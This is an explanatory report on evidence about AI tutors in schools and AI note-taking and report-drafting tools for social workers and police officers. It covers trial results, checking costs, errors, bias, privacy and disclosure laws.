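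AI tutors have so far needed adults to support them. In Tennessee, a teacher or specialist supervised each group of about four to eight pupils. In Sierra Leone, every school had a full-time monitor as well as the teacher, to charge the tablets and fix technical problems. Pupils under 13 could not use Gemini, so schools had to move them to other maths classes during those lessons. Where schools had no room to do this, the researchers left classes with many younger pupils out of the study.

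*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths website Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted each message to the pupil, and an expert tutor approved or revised it before it was sent. Pupils taught this way did at least as well as those whose tutor worked without AI. Checking each message protects pupils from the model's mistakes, but a tutor who has to read them all can't look after many pupils at once.

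Some schools don't want software to do this work at all. An official at one American district told LA School Report that extra help for struggling pupils "has to come from a human teacher", because the district is trying to reduce screen time.

### Could AI tutors take over most teaching?

People who expect AI to take over much of teaching can point to strong evidence that it explains things well. For *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. The participants, tested in the summer of 2026, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, on a video call with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did and was statistically equivalent to human tutoring.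 The cheapest model cost 7 cents per session, compared with about $75 for a human tutor.

The equivalence was clear for maths but not for the verbal questions taken separately. The tutors also had only minimal instructions, so better software might improve on these results.

Other experiments had similar results. In a Harvard physics course, students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, according to Oreopoulos and Low. They also cite a trial in Ghana in which pupils who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp twice a week at school gained 0.36 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary chatbots raised undergraduates' scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and that the gain was still there a week later.

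Some of this evidence also counts against the idea that students need close guidance. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read on their own first. Those who had the tutor from the start did better on the exam. However, students earned money for good results, so they had a reason to use the tutor well.

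The main weakness of this evidence as a guide to schools is that it largely leaves out the problem of motivation. Northcutt and colleagues excluded participants who made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. That is sensible in a study of how well a tutor teaches, but a school can't exclude such pupils, and they are the ones it most needs to reach. An hour of exam preparation also takes much less persistence than ten years of school.

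A more plausible version of the argument is that children still need an adult, but AI could explain the subject while a less specialised adult keeps them working. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials that came close to testing this with an AI reading tutor for primary school pupils. When pupils worked on their own in sessions set aside for it, nearly half never used the tutor, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. According to LA School Report, they were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions. Adults whose job was to encourage the children rather than teach them raised use by only one to four minutes a week, and reading did not improve.

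Better AI tutors may hold children's attention for longer, especially if they can talk and see what a pupil is writing. For now, the argument is most convincing for adults and older students who already want to learn. Even for them, Gregory Kestin, who led the Harvard experiment, told KQED that he did not see the experiment as a case for replacing human interaction. He wants students to learn the basics from the AI tutor before class so he can spend class time on harder problems.

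## Social workers and police officers

Esnaashari and colleagues found that people in social welfare and public safety used generative AI less than those in any other profession they surveyed. Social workers and police officers could use it, though, mostly to record events afterwards, whereas teachers use it mostly to prepare for lessons.

Both jobs involve a lot of writing, so a lack of it does not explain the low rates. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers by the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), their professional body. The surveyed social workers worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers. At the American police department that Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) studied in *No Man's Hand*, officers had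 previously taken an average of 55 minutes to complete a report.

### From a home visit to a case note

Many British councils have given social workers an AI transcription tool. The most common is Magic Notes, made by the company Beam, which 85 councils were using by early 2025. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* and a social worker's account, Ken-Akparanta's *AI note-taking* (2025), describe how it works:

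1. The social worker explains the tool and records the conversation on her work phone.
2. The software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model summarises the transcript and lists follow-up actions, using instructions agreed with the council.
4. The social worker picks a template, such as a case note or a care assessment, and the tool sorts the information under its headings.
5. She corrects the draft and copies it into the council's records.

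She can also skip the recording and dictate her own account after the visit.

Most published figures on time savings come from the councils and organisations that ran the pilots. The table draws on Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* and an account by the children's charity Coram (2025).

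| Pilot | Source of the figures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Swindon | The council | Notes after an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of 4 |
| Ealing | The council | Adult social care staff spent 44–50% less time on administration |
| Somerset | 20 staff, reporting to the council | Practitioners saved about 11 hours a week |
| Pilot described by Coram | The project | Write-ups of supervision meetings took under 10 minutes instead of 40 |

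If Somerset's result held everywhere, the tool would save social workers as many hours as they spent with families in BASW's survey. But none of these results comes from a comparison with similar staff who worked without the tool, and volunteers for a pilot may be unusually keen on it. According to Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*, Swindon's pilot covered 184 meetings, so a few long assessments in the earlier period could have changed the average.

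Swindon also reported that the assessment conversation itself had shortened from 90 to 35 minutes. This may be because social workers no longer had to pause to write, but they may also have spent less time listening. The council's figures don't show whether the conversations became more efficient or worse.

Beam commissioned a more detailed evaluation from two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. They analysed 91 staff members' use of the tool and their feedback in Swindon, Barnet and Camden in 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, and several said it made writing much quicker. Staff also reported misspelt names, repetition and assumptions about people's needs that nobody had discussed. One said colleagues had tried it in meetings about several clients, where it missed information.

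Other social workers have found more serious mistakes. Ken-Akparanta quotes a colleague whose draft assumed that a client had no debts, although the client had clearly described financial difficulties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland. According to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), they had caught "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal thoughts, but other errors may have gone unnoticed.

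Even a good transcript can contain many errors. In the pilot that Coram describes, transcripts were over 96 percent accurate, well above the 85 percent target. If this means 96 percent of words were right, a 40-minute conversation of about 6,000 words would still contain up to 240 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Checking the note and answering for it

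Case notes affect decisions long after the visit. A manager may use them to decide whether a child needs a protection plan, and a judge to decide whether the child can stay at home. Suppose a mother says her partner used to drink heavily, but the draft note reads "he drinks heavily". A colleague who takes over the case a year later may have no reason to doubt it.

Social workers remain fully accountable for their use of AI tools, despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. No one has established how much checking of a tool's writing is enough. Parker found that some social workers spent a few minutes on it, while others spent hours.

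Checking cost is the time and responsibility a worker spends verifying what an AI tool produced. Ignoring responsibility for the moment, the time saved on a note is

time saved = time to write it by hand − time to draft it with AI − time to check it

Suppose an AI tool cuts the time a social worker spends drafting a note from 30 minutes to 10, but checking the draft takes 15. The tool saves 5 minutes, or 17 percent, although drafting is three times as fast. If checking took 20 minutes, the tool would save no time, and if it took an hour, the social worker would lose 40 minutes.

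Improvements in AI may shorten drafting more than checking. If drafting took one minute instead of ten, the saving in this example would rise from 5 to 14 minutes. But if the model made half as many mistakes, checking might still take 15 minutes, because the social worker would have to read the whole note to find any. She could spend less time checking only if she trusted the tool enough to read less, or if she had a faster way to check, such as clicking on a sentence to hear the matching part of the recording.

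A social worker's responsibility for her notes is hard to measure in minutes. If she misses a sentence that the AI tool invented, she may have to explain it to a court or to her professional regulator. She therefore has a reason to check the notes for longer than the average error rate would justify, or to write the most sensitive ones herself.

Handwritten notes contain errors too, especially when a social worker writes them from memory several days later. Parker accepts that transcription tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as those an overworked social worker would write. A fair comparison would count the errors left in both kinds of note after normal checking, but the council pilots mostly measured time.

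### The trial of AI-drafted police reports

The American company Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a similar tool called Draft One. After an incident, the officer enters details such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. The software transcribes the audio from the camera, and a language model drafts the narrative part of the report. The draft can include blanks for the officer to fill in and deliberate errors for her to correct, to make sure she reads it.

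An officer quoted in Axon's publicity, whose department was testing the tool, said it had cut report-writing time by 82 percent. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, Axon's head, Rick Smith, told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could probably be automated. A police sergeant in Arizona called that claim "absurd".

In a 2024 randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues tested whether Draft One saved time. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video on describing their observations and actions aloud for the microphone. The researchers used timestamps to measure how long each of 755 reports took from opening the form to submitting it. They had published their analysis plan in advance.

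The table shows their main result and three versions that exclude the longest reports. The ranges in the last column are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Difference with AI | Plausible range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
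| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

The first row is nearly useless because a few reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps while officers answered other calls. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that report times would have a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but it was more than 500. The other rows are more precise and suggest that Draft One saved at most a few minutes on ordinary reports and may have added time. Excluding long reports is not ideal in a study of report times, but a comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant saving.

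One reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also enter details of every victim, witness, suspect and piece of evidence. Many already used templates for common incidents, so the narrative may have been fairly quick to write. But these explanations don't make the 82 percent figure credible. If the narrative took a third of the time spent on a 47-minute report and the tool cut that time by 82 percent, officers would have saved about 13 minutes, which is well outside the plausible range.

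The trial covered one department during its officers' first weeks with the tool, which used a version of GPT-4, so practice and newer models could improve the result. But Manchester stopped using Draft One later that year, according to Techdirt. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped it after three months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that their deputy chief said the time officers needed to review the drafts had cut into the savings.

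Officers' impressions differed from the timestamps. In a survey after the trial, 48 percent of those who had used the tool said it saved them time. The councils' results also rely partly on what staff reported, so they should be treated with caution. Social workers may still save time, since a care assessment contains far more prose than a typical police report and the reported savings are much larger.

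### Accuracy of the reports and laws on disclosure

Adams and other researchers tested whether AI improves police reports, even if it doesn't make them quicker to write. They had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) recounts that the supervisors rated them no better overall and significantly less accurate. Yet they approved both kinds equally often, so supervisors' approval may not be a reliable safeguard.

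Hertfordshire Constabulary, a British police force, had similar problems when it tried software that turns video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the statements were less readable than officers' own and that some contained invented content. The evaluation covered the first version of the software, which may have improved since.

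An inaccurate police report can affect every stage of a criminal case. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) that the report is often the only official record of an incident. It influences whether a court detains a suspect before trial and what plea bargain a prosecutor offers. Because many cases end in a plea bargain, a defence lawyer may never question the officer about the report in court.

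A lawyer who questions the officer may still be unable to find out which words came from the software. Officers using Draft One sign a statement that they have reviewed the text and made it consistent with their recollection. According to EFF, they then copy the text into their report, and the draft disappears when they close the window. Nobody can later compare the draft with the report to see whether the officer corrected anything.

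Some American states have responded with disclosure laws. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a label on every page of an AI-written police report, as Fluent Nonsense's *The Paperwork Revolution* explains. Departments must also keep the first draft. Utah requires a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that she has checked the report for accuracy.

California's rule on drafts is probably more useful than the labelling requirement, because a defence lawyer can see from the draft what the officer changed, whereas a label only discloses that AI was involved. Neither requirement makes checking faster, and officers may check more carefully if they know a lawyer could ask why they left a false sentence in.

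### Writing as a burden and as a way of thinking

Ken-Akparanta sees much of her paperwork as a burden to remove. She likes writing, but she used to leave visits with a half-legible notebook and rush to type everything up before the end of the day. Now she can listen without taking notes and still have a draft when she leaves. In this view, a social worker's real work is the conversation, and typing it up leaves less energy for the next one.

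Some researchers object that the writing is part of the work. Gillian Ferguson and Maria Leedham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: implications for social work writing*, argue that social workers work through their thinking as they write. To describe a neglected child, for example, a social worker has to decide which facts matter most, and she may notice that two of them are inconsistent. If a tool writes a fluent summary for her, she could miss the inconsistency.

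There is little direct evidence on who is right. Researchers writing for the Scottish organisation Iriss asked 16 justice social workers to assess risk in fictional cases with and without ChatGPT. Justice social workers work with people who have committed offences. Participants valued the tool as a "critical friend" that questioned their assumptions, but one worried that a newer colleague might use it as "a bit more of a crutch". The study recorded what the social workers thought of ChatGPT, but not whether it made their decisions better or worse.

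The answer probably depends on the kind of writing. Assessing whether a father can safely look after a baby takes many more judgments than typing up the minutes of a meeting. It may also depend on whether the social worker thinks the case through before the tool writes a draft. One social worker with dyslexia, ADHD and arthritis told the Turing researchers that she talks to Magic Notes for 20 minutes, explaining her reasoning, and then edits the draft. She still works out what she thinks, but by talking instead of typing. A colleague who reads the tool's summary first may never form her own view.

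A police report is supposed to contain the officer's own recollection. If she first reads a draft written by software, she may come to remember the incident as the draft described it. A department could require her to record a short account before the software shows her anything. That would take time, but it would preserve evidence of what she remembered on her own.

### Confidential data, bias and caseloads

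Case notes contain details of people's health, debts and violence at home, and often these people had little choice about meeting a social worker. Harrow Council in London relies on its public duties, not their consent, as the legal basis for recording them. Its *Magic Notes Privacy Notice* (2025) says that staff will not use Magic Notes if someone objects at the start. If the person objects halfway through, staff stop recording but keep what they have already recorded. One of Ken-Akparanta's colleagues found that some people held back information when she recorded them, though Ken-Akparanta has not experienced this herself.

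Some employers don't allow AI at all in work with clients, partly because of concerns about privacy and other risks, as Rothera and Macdonald (2025) report in *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*. Small organisations may be unable to judge whether a product is safe. About three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and so hardly any IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Some officers use public chatbots on their own initiative, which risks leaking case details.

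Bias is harder for an individual social worker to catch than an invented fact. Researchers at the London School of Economics had language models summarise the same case notes with only the person's gender changed. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men, while women's needs were more likely to be omitted or downplayed. The researchers found a strong effect in Google's Gemma model but none in Meta's Llama 3.

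A social worker who checks one summary about a woman might find nothing wrong with it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many summaries, so councils or regulators have to test for it before staff use the tool. Parker found that councils had no detailed information on how products compare for accuracy or bias.

The Social Workers Union and BASW do not oppose transcription tools in principle. The union's general secretary, John McGowan, wants proper rules and oversight, and warned against using AI as a "quick fix" in place of the support social workers need. BASW asked whether staff would spend the saved time with families or be given more cases. Most of the social workers Parker's institute interviewed could so far decide for themselves how to use that time, but a team leader thought targets or higher caseloads might change this.

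Higher caseloads would also leave less time to check notes. If a manager sees that notes now take 10 minutes to draft and assigns cases accordingly, social workers will have to find another 15 minutes to check them or skip the check. Social workers might also use the time saved to go home earlier, rather than to see families or take on new cases, which would benefit them but is not the benefit councils usually advertise. Research in Practice points out that they routinely work beyond their contracted hours.

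### Which barriers better models would remove

Better models should reduce misspelt names, invented statements and omissions, all of which limited the tools of 2024. They could also reduce gender bias, since one model in the London study already avoided it. As drafts improve, social workers may spend less time correcting them, even if they still have to read every line.

A report written by a model can't include details missing from the model's input. A sound recording of a home visit doesn't capture mould on the wall, an empty fridge or a child who flinches when her stepfather comes in. Social workers can add such observations by hand or dictate them afterwards. Police cameras already record video, so reports written by models that interpret images could include more of what happened. Social workers could film visits too, but many families would probably find this much more intrusive than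 a sound recording.

The most promising improvement to police reports may be to automate the data entry that officers still had to do when they used Draft One. An AI agent could copy names and addresses from the transcript into the right fields, but the department would first have to connect it to its records system. A similar connection has helped social workers in North Yorkshire, where the council built a search tool that reads case files. They can now find a child's safety plan in an average of 10 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Research in Practice notes that such custom tools cost far more to set up and run than ready-made ones.

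Accountability would change only if employers, regulators or courts changed the rules. If a tool had a low and well-documented error rate, a council might let staff check only a sample of routine notes and itself accept responsibility for the rest. This would be harder to justify for a note that a court might use to decide whether to remove a child from home.

The public may also object. In an experiment described in slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios, in which a social worker either took notes by hand, used Magic Notes and checked the summary, or used Magic Notes without checking the summary. The carers were quite happy with the tool when the social worker checked the summary, but strongly disliked its use without checking.
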